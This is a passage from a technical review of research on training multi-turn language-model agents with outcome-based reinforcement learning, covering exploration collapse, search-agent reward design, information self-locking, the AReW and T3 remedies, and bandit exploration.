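A small spread in rewards can also mean either that the agent almost always fails or that it almost always succeeds. If the reward is either 0 or 1 and the agent succeeds with probability $p$, the standard deviation is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which is zero when $p$ is 0 or 1.

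The researchers' remedy, StarPO-S, trains only on the starting situations whose rollouts differ most in reward, and loosens the limits on how much one update can change the model. In Frozen Lake under PPO, keeping the most variable 75 per cent of the rollouts delayed the collapse from step 100 to step 140, and keeping only half prevented it. The gains were smaller under GRPO.

Tajwar and colleagues used a related idea to choose training topics for the game twenty questions. They drew more topics from the difficulty levels at which the number of turns varied most relative to its average. After three rounds, the success rate was 1.4 percentage points higher than when topics were chosen at random.

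Wang and colleagues also found that agents' written reasoning shrank from 307 tokens to 90 over 200 training steps in Sokoban. The reward did not depend on whether the reasoning was sound, and some agents earned high rewards with reasoning that did not match the state of the game. Shorter reasoning is not necessarily worse. In the two-option game, it fell from 66 tokens to 18, yet agents trained to reason still scored 100 per cent, compared with 81 per cent for agents trained without reasoning. In Sokoban, reasoning made almost no difference to the score.

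The Echo Trap is mainly a loss of exploration during training. The two-option game lasts one turn and Sokoban tests planning, so neither shows whether an agent would stop asking questions. Zou and colleagues describe a failure that directly involves questions and replies, information self-locking.

### Do search agents need a reward for searching?

Search agents offer a more direct test. The agent reads a factual question, sends any number of queries to a search engine, reads the returned passages and then answers. The outcome reward is 1 if the answer exactly matches the reference and 0 otherwise. Two studies from 2025 differ on whether this reward is enough to teach agents to search well.

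Jin, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study on Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning-Search Interleaved LLM Agents*, found extra rewards for retrieval unnecessary. They trained models of 3 and 7 billion parameters and added a bonus of 0.1 when the final answer was wrong but the retrieved passages contained the right one. The bonus left the average score almost unchanged in one of four comparisons and lowered it by 1 to 5 percentage points in the other three. They argue that the bonus didn't help because a good search already earns a reward by leading to a correct answer.

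Their experiments with different search engines support this. When the engine returned random passages, a 7-billion-parameter agent quickly learned to stop searching. With a weak keyword-matching engine, it searched more and more often to make up for poor results. With a strong engine, it searched a moderate amount. Training on the outcome thus adjusted how much the agent searched to how useful a search was. Another query to the random engine would not have raised the expected result, so giving up on it was not premature commitment. The agent with random passages answered 24 per cent of questions correctly, compared with 43 per cent for the one with the strongest engine.

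Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Outcome Reward*, studied a 3-billion-parameter agent after outcome-only training. In 23 per cent of episodes, the agent had at least one of three search faults: it did not search at all, repeated a query, or sent an invalid one. It answered 20 per cent of questions correctly in these episodes and 52 per cent in the others.

That gap does not measure how much harm the faults do, because difficult questions may cause both repeated queries and wrong answers. Most failed searches also had none of these faults. The faults appeared in a third of the episodes in which the 3-billion-parameter model never retrieved the answer, and in a fifth of such episodes for a 7-billion-parameter model.

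To improve searching, Wang, Wei and colleagues split training into two stages. The first rewarded the agent only if a retrieved passage contained the answer, and the second rewarded only a correct final answer. For the smaller model, the share of faulty episodes fell to 15 per cent after the first stage and 7 per cent after the second. Rewarding only the final answer therefore reduced faults once the agent had learned to search, but left many more when used from the start.

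The studies use the same training questions and the same seven test sets, so their average scores can be compared. All the agents below were trained with GRPO. A base model has learned only to continue text, while an instruct model has also been trained to follow instructions.

| Starting model | Rewards | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct | Correct answer only | 33.6% | 39.6% |
| Instruct | Retrieval first, then correct answer | 36.3% | 41.8% |
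| Base | Correct answer only | 31.2% | 35.0% |
| Base | Correct answer and format | 38.2% | 42.0% |
| Base | Correct answer, format and retrieval bonus | 38.5% | 41.0% |

Two-stage training helped the instruct models, but base models trained with a simple reward for correct format did slightly better without any reward for retrieval. Format matters because a badly formatted query never reaches the search engine, and Wang, Wei and colleagues counted invalid queries among the agents' faults. Some of what looks like a failure to explore may therefore come from using the search tool incorrectly. However, the format reward lowered both instruct models' scores under GRPO.

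The conclusions conflict less than they appear to because the two studies tested different interventions. Jin and colleagues added a small bonus for wrong answers to the main reward and found that it didn't help base models. Wang, Wei and colleagues tested a separate period of search practice and found that it helped instruct models. About 60 per cent of the smaller instruct model's average gain came from a single test set, Bamboogle, where its score rose from 23.2 to 34.7 per cent. Neither study combined search practice with a base model and a format reward.

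The timing of the rewards also mattered. When Wang, Wei and colleagues gave both rewards at once, the smaller model averaged 35.0 per cent, between the outcome-only and two-stage results. Practising search for too long in the first stage was harmful. After about 50 steps, the share of correct answers dropped abruptly even though retrieval kept improving, because that stage did not reward good answers.

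### New behaviour or a better selection?

Training can only reinforce what appears in the rollouts. Jin and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter model that specialised in reasoning. Early in training, it rarely called the search engine successfully, so it had few successful searches to learn from. Its average score after GRPO training was 10 per cent, compared with 42 per cent for the general-purpose model of the same size.

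PAPRIKA has the same dependence because it trains the model to imitate its own successes. The starting model solved 84 per cent of the twenty-questions training topics at least once in 20 attempts. It solved only 39 per cent of the Mastermind codes at least once in 100 attempts, so the remaining codes provided no successful episodes to imitate.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, make the stronger claim that reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers mostly makes a model better at producing solutions it could already find. Their evidence comes from pass@k scores, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. If training taught new abilities, the trained model should stay ahead of the original however many attempts both get.

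Suppose a starting model solves problem A in 10 per cent of attempts and problem B in 2 per cent. Training raises the success rate on A to 90 per cent but lowers the rate on B to zero. With one attempt per problem, the average success rate rises from 6 to 45 per cent. With 256 attempts per problem, the starting model almost certainly solves both, while the trained model solves only A.

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in tests of mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, with models of 7 to 32 billion parameters. The trained models solved more problems when given one attempt, but the starting models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On one mathematics test, the 32-billion-parameter starting model was about 9 percentage points ahead at 128 attempts.

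Lucky guesses could produce the same pattern, so the researchers read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems in a set of school mathematics questions. The starting model had answered 25 of these problems correctly, and had produced at least one valid line of reasoning for 24 of them. Unlike reinforcement learning, training a model on a stronger model's solutions extended the range of problems it could solve. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues instead that reinforcement learning with a curriculum of training tasks can take a model beyond its starting abilities.

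In all these tasks the model writes one long answer, and Yue and colleagues suggest that multi-turn interaction might overcome the limit. One reason is that improvements at each turn compound over a long episode. Suppose a task requires ten good questions in a row and the starting model asks a good one 10 per cent of the time. It will complete the sequence about once in ten billion attempts, so pass@k would be close to zero at any practical $k$. If training raises the chance of a good question to 90 per cent at each turn, the agent will succeed in 35 per cent of episodes. The trained agent could then regularly complete an investigation that the starting model almost never could, even though the starting model could already ask each of the questions.

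The same arithmetic shows how hard this is to learn from outcome reward alone. An agent that succeeds once in ten billion attempts will almost certainly never receive a reward. Training can strengthen the behaviour only if the agent is given easier tasks, or tasks on which a few good questions already improve the odds.

### How the starting model affects exploration

Zhang, Makhija and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Mask the Environment*, tested how much the starting model matters for agents that type commands into a computer terminal. Such agents usually start by learning to imitate a stronger model's commands, but not to predict the terminal's output. The researchers trained one set of agents this way and a second set to predict both the commands and the output, using the same 50,000 episodes. They then gave both sets the same GRPO training, with a reward only for completing the task. The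 results below are for agents with 8 billion parameters on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 terminal tasks.

| Training | pass@1 | pass@4 | pass@8 | pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commands only | 9.2% | 18.2% | 21.9% | 24.7% |
| Commands only, then GRPO | 12.3% | 18.7% | 21.0% | 23.6% |
| Commands and output | 7.9% | 16.1% | 19.7% | 22.5% |
| Commands and output, then GRPO | 11.0% | 19.3% | 23.6% | 27.0% |

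GRPO improved the first-attempt score of the agent that had learned only commands. It slightly lowered that agent's scores at 8 and 16 attempts, though the drops were small enough to be chance. Yue and colleagues describe a similar pattern. The agent that had also learned to predict output improved at every number of attempts. Both agents were trained with the same reward and algorithm, so outcome reward does not always cause the narrowing.

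Zhang and colleagues attributed the difference to how much the agents' commands still varied after training. Both agents chose the first few tokens of a command with similar certainty, but the agent that had learned to predict output kept more variety in the arguments, settings and file paths that followed. In one successful episode, it changed the launch settings of a virtual machine one at a time until it found a memory configuration that worked. Adding randomness to the other agent did not close the gap, so variety alone was not enough.

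This agent also solved three tasks that the other GRPO agent and all the agents without GRPO failed. This is weak evidence of a new ability, because an agent that succeeds once in fifty tries has a 72 per cent chance of failing all 16 attempts. The evidence so far suggests that outcome reward mainly strengthens ways of gathering information that a model already uses occasionally. The agent gains more when more useful alternatives are still likely enough to appear in its rollouts.

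### A penalty for seeing nothing new

Even an agent that learns to succeed may waste much of its episode. In *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents*, Dupty, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks such as finding a knife, cleaning it and putting it away. They subtracted one fortieth of the success reward whenever the environment returned text that the agent had already seen in that episode. For a fixed number of observations, fewer repeats mean more distinct observations, so avoiding the penalty means seeing more of the environment.

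The researchers trained two agents with PPO for 100 steps, with only the penalty differing between them. They tested both agents in rooms that had not appeared in training.

| Behaviour in unfamiliar rooms | No penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Steps that returned a repeated observation | 61.8% | 36.6% |
| Exploratory actions that revealed something new | 40.4% | 67.1% |
| Different locations visited per episode | 4.87 | 6.88 |
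| Episodes in which the agent found the target object | 64.8% | 85.9% |

The agent with the penalty also completed more tasks, and its success rate exceeded the other agent's only after it had begun to explore more widely. Each agent was trained only once, and the one without the penalty might have improved with more training.

The agent with the penalty also did better after full training. It completed 94.5 per cent of tasks in unfamiliar rooms, while an agent using GiGPO, a variant of GRPO that gives finer credit to individual steps, completed 82.8 per cent. However, the two agents also differed in their training algorithm. On WebShop, the penalty agent repeated itself in 41 per cent of steps, nearly as often as the GiGPO agent, which did so in 43 per cent.

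The penalty suits ALFWorld because the environment always describes the same situation in the same words. Dupty and colleagues note that more varied text would need a subtler measure of novelty. In twenty questions, for example, once the agent has heard both "yes" and "no", every later reply repeats an earlier one, so the penalty would be the same for a question that halves the candidates and one that rules out nothing.

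## Why can rewarding only the result teach an agent to stop asking?

An informative question raises the chance of success only if the agent uses the reply, and an agent can learn to use replies only if some of them are informative. When the only reward comes at the end, a weakness in either skill slows the learning of the other. The agent can get stuck asking questions that reveal little and making poor use of the replies, a failure that Zou and colleagues call information self-locking.

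The researchers divide the agent's work into action selection (choosing what to ask) and belief tracking (revising its belief after each reply). One language model does both jobs, but in most of the experiments it writes a question in one round and an updated estimate in the next, so the researchers can measure each skill separately.

### A toy model

The following example is an illustration and does not come from the paper. Suppose two equally likely candidates remain, and the agent can ask one question before it names one of them. It asks an informative question with probability $q$. If it does, it uses the reply correctly with probability $u$. In all other cases it guesses, and is right half the time. Its chance of success is

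$$J = qu + 0.5(1 - qu) = 0.5 + 0.5\,qu$$

The slope of $J$ with respect to each skill shows how strongly outcome reward pushes training to improve that skill:

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial q} = 0.5\,u \qquad\qquad \frac{\partial J}{\partial u} = 0.5\,q$$

If the agent never uses replies, it wins half its games however good its questions are. If it never asks an informative question, it gets no useful replies to practise using. When $q$ and $u$ are both 0.1, the agent wins 50.5 per cent of its games. Perfecting either skill alone would raise this only to 55 per cent, while perfecting both would raise it to 100 per cent.

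Random variation can hide such a weak signal. When $u$ is 0.1, the agent succeeds in 55 per cent of games with an informative question and 50 per cent of games without one. It takes about 800 games of each kind for that gap to reach twice its standard error. When $u$ is 0.9, the success rates are 95 and 50 per cent, and about six games of each kind are enough.

In this model, starting near zero slows learning but doesn't prevent it. If training changes $q$ and $u$ in proportion to the slopes, both grow exponentially from any start above zero. An agent that starts with both at 0.01 takes about 2.4 times as long to reach 0.5 as one that starts with both at 0.1.

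A turn penalty can make the slow start a trap. Let $q$ now be the chance of asking, and let each question subtract $c$ from the reward. The slope for $q$ becomes $0.5u - c$, which is negative whenever $u$ is below $2c$. With a penalty of 0.05, an agent that uses fewer than one reply in ten learns to ask less often. It then gets even less practice with replies.

### Earlier forms of the problem

Researchers knew of this difficulty before they trained language agents. *Decoupling Exploration and Exploitation for Meta-Reinforcement Learning without Sacrifices* (2020) calls it a chicken-and-egg problem and gives the example of a robot cook in an unfamiliar kitchen. Looking for the ingredients leads to reward only if the robot can cook with them, but it can't practise cooking until it has found them. The paper proposes giving the part of the agent that does the task a label identifying each training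 kitchen, so that part can learn to use information before the exploring part has learned to find any.

*Towards Goal-Oriented Agents for Evolving Problems Observed via Conversation* (Free, Langworthy and colleagues, 2023) describes an agent that at first avoided asking questions. The agent had to steer a square to a circle on a six-by-six grid that it could not see. It was a small recurrent neural network, a long short-term memory (LSTM) with 64 units, that chose each message from 14 fixed options. Some messages told a simulated user to move the square, and others asked where things were. The agent lost 1 point every turn and gained 60 for reaching the circle.

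A question used a turn, just as a move did, but could not complete the task by itself, and the agent could not use the replies until its network had learned to interpret them. Free and colleagues report that the agent first learned to search by moving, and turned to questions only after a long period of slow improvement. In the end, about 39 per cent of its turns were questions, and it completed 79 per cent of tasks. A bonus for asking sped up training slightly but did not change the success rate.

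The agent therefore escaped without help, but it needed 453,000 episodes to succeed half the time, or 324,000 when training began with easy grids. Language agents are far more expensive to run and get far fewer attempts. Zou and colleagues' PPO training lasted 200 updates, so a delay that the small network had enough training to get past might take up a language agent's entire run.

### The theorem

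Zou and colleagues prove a more general result about two quantities. Let $I$ be the amount by which the agent's questions would raise a perfect Bayesian reasoner's confidence in the true answer over an episode. Let $C$ be the sum of all the increases in the agent's own confidence in the true answer. The theorem covers agents for which both quantities are below set thresholds. If $\eta$ is the size of a training update, one update can raise them by at most

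$$\Delta I \le \eta\,\alpha\, C \qquad\qquad \Delta C \le \eta\,(\beta_I I + \beta_C C)$$

plus terms that become negligible when $\eta$ is small. The symbols $\alpha$, $\beta_I$ and $\beta_C$ are positive constants that depend on the task and the model.

As in the toy model, how much an agent's questions can improve depends only on its belief tracking. Belief tracking depends less on the questions, because the agent can also learn to make better use of the same few replies. This fits the training runs, in which belief tracking sometimes improved early and then levelled off while the questions stayed poor.

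The theorem also gives a minimum number of updates an agent needs to leave the low-skill region. This minimum grows with the logarithm of the ratio between the threshold and the starting level, so starting ten times lower adds a fixed number of updates to the minimum rather than multiplying it by ten.

The proof rests on several assumptions:

- The environment always gives the same reply to the same question, and the expected reward depends smoothly on the agent's final confidence in the true answer.
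- The average progress an agent can make in one turn is at most a constant times $C$.
- Misread replies do the same average damage whichever question the agent asks.
- No belief that the agent can reach opens up much more information than its questions supply overall.
- A small difference in confidence now leads to at most a proportionate difference later.
- The model's weights affect both quantities at a limited rate.

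The argument depends heavily on the assumption about progress in one turn, which comes close to stating that a poor belief tracker cannot gain much from any single question. That is plausible for an agent that ignores most replies, but less so for one that handles simple replies well and complicated ones badly, because it could benefit from a well-chosen simple question. The assumption about damage is also doubtful for language models, since a long technical reply is easier to misread than a "yes".

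The proof also considers a separate update for each skill, whereas real training changes one set of weights for both. Nobody has measured the constants for a real model, so we can't use the theorem to calculate how many updates a particular agent would need. The theorem limits how fast the two skills can improve but doesn't imply that either will get worse, and experiments are needed to determine whether real agents lock.

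### Evidence from film preferences and diagnosis

Most of the experiments used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In one task, the agent sees a list of films with scores on several attributes and has to estimate how much a user cares about each attribute. For each question, it picks two films and two or three attributes, and the user says which film is better on those attributes alone.

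The agent learns nothing from asking a user to compare two films if one has both better acting and a better story, because every user will prefer that one. The user's choice shows which quality matters more to them when one film has better acting and the other a better story. Zou and colleagues could therefore check automatically whether a question was informative. The agent's prompt included an instruction to avoid one-sided comparisons.

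The other task adapts the patient interviews of *MediQ* (2024). The agent scores four possible answers to a medical question and updates the scores after each of the simulated patient's replies. The researchers counted how many new clinical facts each question brought out. They measured belief tracking by how far the correct answer's score rose above that of the highest-scoring wrong answer.

Training the Qwen model with PPO and an outcome reward raised its reward on both tasks, but the model's questions did not become more informative and at times became less so. Its belief tracking improved only a little.

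To find out why, the researchers took fixed sequences of questions and replies and changed only what processed the replies. When the agent updated its own beliefs, more informative questions brought little extra reward. When a hand-written rule or a stronger language model did the updating, the informativeness of the questions correlated much more strongly with reward. This is the most direct evidence for the proposed mechanism, because the questions were useful but the agent's own updating kept the reward from reflecting that.

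Search agents show a similar gap between the results they achieve and the questions they ask. *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols* (2026) found that three of four trained search agents wrote queries with lower recall than their untrained counterparts, so their queries found less of the relevant material. Recall fell by 4.5 points for Search-R1, the method that rewards only the final outcome.

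### Did the trained model ignore the patient?

In another test, Zou and colleagues replaced everything the MediQ patient said with "Unknown". This cut the model's accuracy from 41.25 to 30.50 per cent before training, but only from 61.00 to 55.50 per cent after training. Training also raised belief consistency, a measure of how far the agent stuck to its first judgement, from 78.7 to 92.8. The researchers conclude that outcome reward had made the agent stubborn and less dependent on what the patient said.

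The trained score of 61.00 is well above the 50.50 in the paper's main results for the Qwen model after plain PPO, so the figures may come from a different run or model.

A more favourable reading is that the model learned to make better use of the opening facts. Its accuracy with no information from the patient rose by 25 points, from little better than guessing among four answers to more than half. The larger model that Huang and colleagues tested scored higher from the opening information alone, without special training, so reaching that accuracy does not require a trick.

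A model that gets more cases right from the start leaves fewer for the replies to correct. Before training, 69.5 per cent of cases would have been wrong without the replies, which raised accuracy by 10.75 percentage points, a net correction of 15 per cent of the errors. After training, 44.5 per cent would have been wrong, and the replies raised accuracy by 5.5 points, or 12 per cent of the errors. By this measure, the trained model used the replies almost as well as before, and the cases it would still have got wrong without them were probably harder. A better first judgement also needs less revision, so higher consistency doesn't necessarily mean that the model is ignoring the replies.

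The "Unknown" test therefore shows that most of the improvement came from something other than questioning patients, but not that training made the agent ignore them. Cases that share an opening but have different correct answers, like the case families that Huang and colleagues built, would show whether training had that effect.

The film task offers stronger evidence of locking because the agent starts with no information about the user, only a weight of 0.5 for every attribute. It succeeds if its final estimate is closer to the truth than this starting estimate by a small set margin. In the version with three attributes per question, plain PPO raised the Qwen model's success rate only from 10 to 18 per cent. GPT-5 rated the informativeness of the trained agents' questions at 0.18 on average, compared with 0.67 for an agent trained with the remedy described below.

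### When agents stop searching altogether

The protocol in these two tasks calls for a question every other round, so a locked agent asks poor questions instead of none. A search agent, however, can stop searching altogether. *MultiAgent-OPD* (2026) tracked a system of several cooperating models whose searcher learned from the reward for the final answer. It tested the system on the same 1,000 questions throughout training.

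| Training step | Runs that searched | Runs that gave a final answer | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 98.8% | 64.8% | 27.0% |
| 200 | 99.6% | 78.8% | 30.9% |
| 300 | 99.5% | 49.9% | 26.0% |
| 400 | 0% | 99.3% | 21.8% |
| 500 | 0% | 99.5% | 19.2% |

At step 300, half the runs ended without an answer. By step 400, the system never searched and almost always answered. If unfinished runs were counted as wrong, about 52 per cent of the answers it gave at step 300 were correct, compared with 22 per cent at step 400. The system may have stopped searching because this helped it finish, which differs from the mechanism Zou and colleagues describe. The experiment did not isolate the cause.

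Outcome reward can also make an agent search more. By step 50, a search agent trained on the final result in *SAAS* (2026) almost never answered without searching, and it increasingly kept searching after it had enough information. The toy model allows for both results because the reward favours asking when the agent can already benefit from the replies. This also fits Jin and colleagues' experiment with different search engines, in which the agent stopped searching when the engine returned random passages.

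Outcome reward can also make an agent slightly less accurate overall. In *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs*, Sin, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters on visual puzzles that required collecting evidence. On average across three sets of tests, outcome reward lowered accuracy by 1.0 percentage point with GRPO and 5.1 with PPO.

### Moving credit to the useful turns

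Zou and colleagues propose a remedy called AReW, for advantage reweighting. It labels turns as helpful or unhelpful and adjusts their advantages:

$$\hat{A}_t = A_t + \lambda w_t, \qquad w_t = \begin{cases} +1/P & \text{if turn } t \text{ was helpful} \\ -1/N & \text{if turn } t \text{ was unhelpful} \\ 0 & \text{if it has no label} \end{cases}$$

Here $A_t$ is the ordinary advantage from the outcome reward, $P$ and $N$ are the numbers of helpful and unhelpful turns in the episode, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the correction. Suppose an episode fails after four questions, only one of which was helpful, and every turn has an advantage of −0.58. With $\lambda = 1$, the helpful question's advantage becomes +0.42 and the others' become −0.91, so training encourages the helpful question even though the episode failed.

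The corrections add up to zero within each episode, so they move credit between turns without changing the reward. They also require at least one turn of each kind. AReW therefore doesn't help an agent that never asks an informative question, and neither does outcome reward.

The labels, called critiques, are easy to produce. A MediQ question counts as helpful if it is new and the patient can answer it. A film comparison is helpful if each film is better on at least one of the chosen attributes. For belief tracking, the usual test is whether the agent's estimate moved towards the truth after the reply. Like an outcome reward, this test requires the true answer during training.

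The table shows the average reward, multiplied by 100, on three of the paper's tasks. The film task is the version with three attributes per question. The troubleshooting task is the harder of two tasks in which the agent diagnoses a faulty device or system.

| Task and model | Untrained | Plain PPO | AReW, questions only | AReW, questions and beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film preferences, Qwen | 10.0 | 18.3 | 32.0 | 80.3 |
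| Film preferences, Llama | 12.3 | 11.0 | 73.0 | 77.7 |
| MediQ, Qwen | 39.0 | 50.5 | 57.3 | 61.3 |
| MediQ, Llama | 35.3 | 63.5 | 71.8 | 70.8 |
| Troubleshooting, Qwen | 13.3 | 21.3 | 36.0 | 42.3 |
| Troubleshooting, Llama | 17.3 | 31.0 | 42.0 | 49.0 |

Zou and colleagues report notable gains over plain PPO in 27 of 28 comparisons across seven tasks, two models and both versions of AReW; the remaining gain was 0.4 points. On the film task, the Qwen model needed critiques of both its questions and its belief tracking to reach 80 per cent, as one would expect if weakness in each skill limited the other. The Llama model reached 73 per cent with critiques of its questions alone, so its belief tracking either was already better or improved once the replies became useful.

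Plain PPO sometimes worked. In a version of the film task where every comparison covers all the attributes, it raised the Llama model's score from 3 to 55 with eight attributes, but only from 5.7 to 6.0 with six. Because the two tasks are so similar, these results suggest that small differences or luck early in training can decide whether an agent escapes.

Zou and colleagues also saw locking with GRPO and GSPO (a variant that treats each response as a unit), and they suggest that sampling more rollouts may not be enough to prevent it. But their GRPO runs used only three rollouts per prompt. The toy model suggests that an agent with weak belief tracking might need hundreds of rollouts to tell a good question from a bad one, so these runs were not a strong test of whether more rollouts would help.

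### How much do the critiques have to be right?

According to a second theorem in the paper, AReW makes questions more informative than plain training would if the critiques' average accuracy is above 50%, with the turns that matter most counting for more in the average. Zou and colleagues tested this by flipping critiques at random while training the Qwen model.

| Critiques flipped | Film preferences | Troubleshooting |
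|---|---|---|
| None | 80.3 | 36.0 |
| 10% | 40.0 | 30.3 |
| 20% | 65.0 | 29.0 |
| 30% | 31.3 | 27.6 |
| 40% | 22.3 | 30.6 |
| 50% | 30.3 | 23.3 |
| Plain PPO | 18.3 | 21.3 |

AReW beat plain PPO however many critiques were flipped, but its score did not fall steadily as the share of flipped critiques rose. On the film task, flipping 10 per cent lowered the score more than flipping 20 per cent. At 50 per cent the critiques contain no information, yet AReW scored 12 points above plain PPO. Either random pushes help an agent out of the locked state, or results vary by 12 points or more from one run to the next. If the variation is that large, many of AReW's smaller gains are uncertain, though the 62-point gain on the film task is too large for it to explain.

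The researchers also tried adding the same critiques directly to the reward. With accurate critiques, this worked almost as well on the film task, scoring 73.7 against AReW's 80.3. Flipping 20 per cent of the critiques lowered its score to 32.3 and AReW's to 65.0. In another test, which changed some negative critiques to positive, the agent with the added reward produced far more positively labelled turns than the AReW agent but solved fewer tasks. Adding critiques to the reward gives an agent more reward for every positive label it collects, whereas AReW divides a fixed amount of credit among them.

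The results also depended on the strength of the correction, $\lambda$. The agent stayed locked when $\lambda$ was too small. When $\lambda$ was too large, performance improved quickly at first but often collapsed later.

### Letting the customer do the repairs

Zou and colleagues also tested AReW on the telecom section of τ²-bench, a customer-service benchmark, with a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model as the agent and GPT-4o as the customer. The agent must fix some faults with the company's tools, but others require the customer to change something on their phone.

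With plain PPO, the agent learned to talk the customer through repairs and used its own tools less and less. This solved some of the tasks, so it earned rewards early on. Around step 60, the agent was still failing tasks that needed a repair on the company's side. With AReW, the agent kept using its own tools, and its average reward after 70 steps was 0.50, compared with 0.20 for plain PPO.

The researchers describe this as a practical form of self-locking, but it is a looser case than the others because the agent kept gathering information. It found one way of earning the reward and practised it at the expense of another. The critiques also gave the agent more help. In a simpler version of the test without a customer, an action counted as helpful if it newly matched a step that the benchmark expected. If the version with a customer used the same labels, they revealed much more about the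 solution than labels that only show whether a question was answered.

### Cutting off confused rollouts

An earlier method from largely the same team deals with what happens after an agent's belief has moved away from the truth. In *Reducing Belief Deviation in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM Agents*, Zou, Chen and colleagues (2025) assume that the further the belief is from the truth, the larger the model's errors in updating it. They prove that beyond some point the agent is in what they call a belief trap, where it can no longer expect to make progress, whatever it asks.

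The turns in the trap can also reduce the credit that earlier good questions get. In common versions of PPO, the advantage of a question is roughly the sum of the changes in the predicted chance of success from that question onward. Suppose a good question raises the prediction from 0.2 to 0.4, but the agent then becomes confused and fails. The changes are +0.2 and −0.4, which add up to −0.2, so training discourages the good question. If the sum stops before the decline, the question gets +0.2.

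The remedy, called T3, ends a training rollout once the agent appears to be trapped. Since nobody can observe the trap directly, each task has its own warning sign:

- When guessing a hidden number, the agent makes a guess that earlier replies have already ruled out.
- When identifying a logic circuit, it fails to eliminate a candidate for three turns in a row.
- In a puzzle about a strange story, it gets the reply "unknown" five times in a row.
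- When estimating film preferences, its estimate moves away from the truth twice in a row.

Zou and colleagues tested T3 with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and three training algorithms. The table shows the share of correct answers on the number task and on a task in which the agent estimates the user's preferences and then recommends new films.

| Training | Number, plain | Number, with T3 | Films, plain | Films, with T3 |
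|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.9% | – | 27.7% | – |
| PPO | 91.6% | 94.0% | 24.3% | 38.0% |
| GRPO | 61.3% | 91.4% | 12.0% | 32.7% |
| GSPO | 96.1% | 99.7% | 14.7% | 55.7% |

Outcome reward alone was nearly enough to solve the number task under PPO and GSPO, so it does not always lock the agent. On film recommendations, all three algorithms left the model worse than before training, and T3 reversed the decline each time. T3 brought more than marginal gains on 14 of 18 measures across all the tasks. Its shorter rollouts also reduced the text the model had to generate.

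Some of T3's benefit may come from shorter rollouts alone. On the circuit task, plain PPO scored 61.7 per cent and T3 scored 77.8 per cent. Ending rollouts at random, with a 10 per cent chance at each step, scored 69.0 per cent, almost half of T3's gain. Raising that chance to 50 per cent reduced the score to 13.2 per cent, presumably because few rollouts lasted long enough for the agent to learn anything.

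T3 keeps training from penalizing good questions for confusion that comes later, but it does not teach the agent to interpret replies. The 3-billion-parameter model in the study gained less from T3 than the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models. Zou and colleagues suggest that a weaker model may lose track so early that little useful experience remains once T3 cuts off the rest of the attempt.

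## Do trained agents commit to an answer too early?

An agent that understands every reply can still learn to stop asking questions if each one reduces its reward. For example, an agent might have one guess to identify a secret animal from sixteen equally likely candidates. A correct guess earns 1, and each question halves the list and subtracts 0.1 from the reward.

| Questions before the guess | Chance of guessing right | Cost of the questions | Expected reward |
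|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.25% | 0 | 0.0625 |
| 1 | 12.5% | 0.1 | 0.025 |
| 2 | 25% | 0.2 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 50% | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 100% | 0.4 | 0.6 |

The agent gets the highest reward by asking four questions before guessing. If it asks only one or two, it gets less than it would by guessing immediately, so asking helps only if it asks at least three.

Training can get stuck at this dip. As an illustration, let $p$ be the chance that the agent asks another question instead of guessing, the same each time until it has asked four. Its expected reward is

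$$J(p) = 0.0625 - 0.0375p + 0.025p^2 + 0.15p^3 + 0.4p^4$$

The expected reward falls until $p$ reaches about 0.19 and rises from there. The policy gradient follows this slope, so an agent that starts below 0.19 learns to guess immediately, and one that starts above it learns to ask all four questions. At $p = 0.1$, only one episode in 10,000 contains four questions, so the agent has almost no chance to discover how much reward they bring. The agent gets trapped because of the penalty for each question. If the penalty is below 0.0625, even the first question adds more reward than it takes away, and training pushes the agent towards asking from any starting $p$ above zero.

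### Abandoning the best option

In a guessing game, the experimenter decides what a question costs. In a bandit problem, where the payoffs are unknown, exploring has a price of its own, because each try at a doubtful option gives up what the agent's current favourite would probably have paid. The standard measure of performance is regret, the reward an agent loses by not choosing the best option every time:

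$$\text{Regret}_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \left(\mu^* - \mu_{a_t}\right)$$

Here $\mu^*$ is the average payoff of the best option, and $\mu_{a_t}$ is the average payoff of the option chosen at step $t$. An agent that settles on the wrong option keeps adding to its regret for the rest of the episode.

A classic method for keeping regret low is the upper confidence bound algorithm, or UCB. At each step it picks the option with the highest value of

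$$Q_t(a) + C\sqrt{\frac{\log t}{N_t(a)}}$$

where $Q_t(a)$ is the option's average payoff so far, $N_t(a)$ is the number of times the agent has tried it, and $C$ sets how much to explore. The second term is a bonus for uncertainty. Suppose $C$ is 0.5 and the agent is at step 50. An option with an average of 0.7 after 40 tries scores 0.86, while one with an average of 0.2 after two tries scores 0.90. UCB therefore tries the option that looks worse, because two tries are weak evidence against it.

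Average regret can hide a few very bad runs. In *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?* (2024), Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues therefore counted suffix failures, runs in which the agent never chooses the best option again after a given step. They tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2, which are several generations old. In the main problem, one of five buttons gave a reward 60 per cent of the time and the other four 40 per cent. With the simplest prompt, GPT-4 had suffix failures in more than 60 per cent of 20 runs, each 500 steps long.

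The only combination of model and prompt that explored well was GPT-4 with a prompt that hinted at exploring, let it reason, and kept a running summary of each button's results. GPT-4 failed when the same prompt gave a raw list of past results instead of the summary, so part of its difficulty was keeping track of what it had learned. With some other combinations, the model pressed all the buttons about equally often and never narrowed them down, which is the opposite of committing too early.

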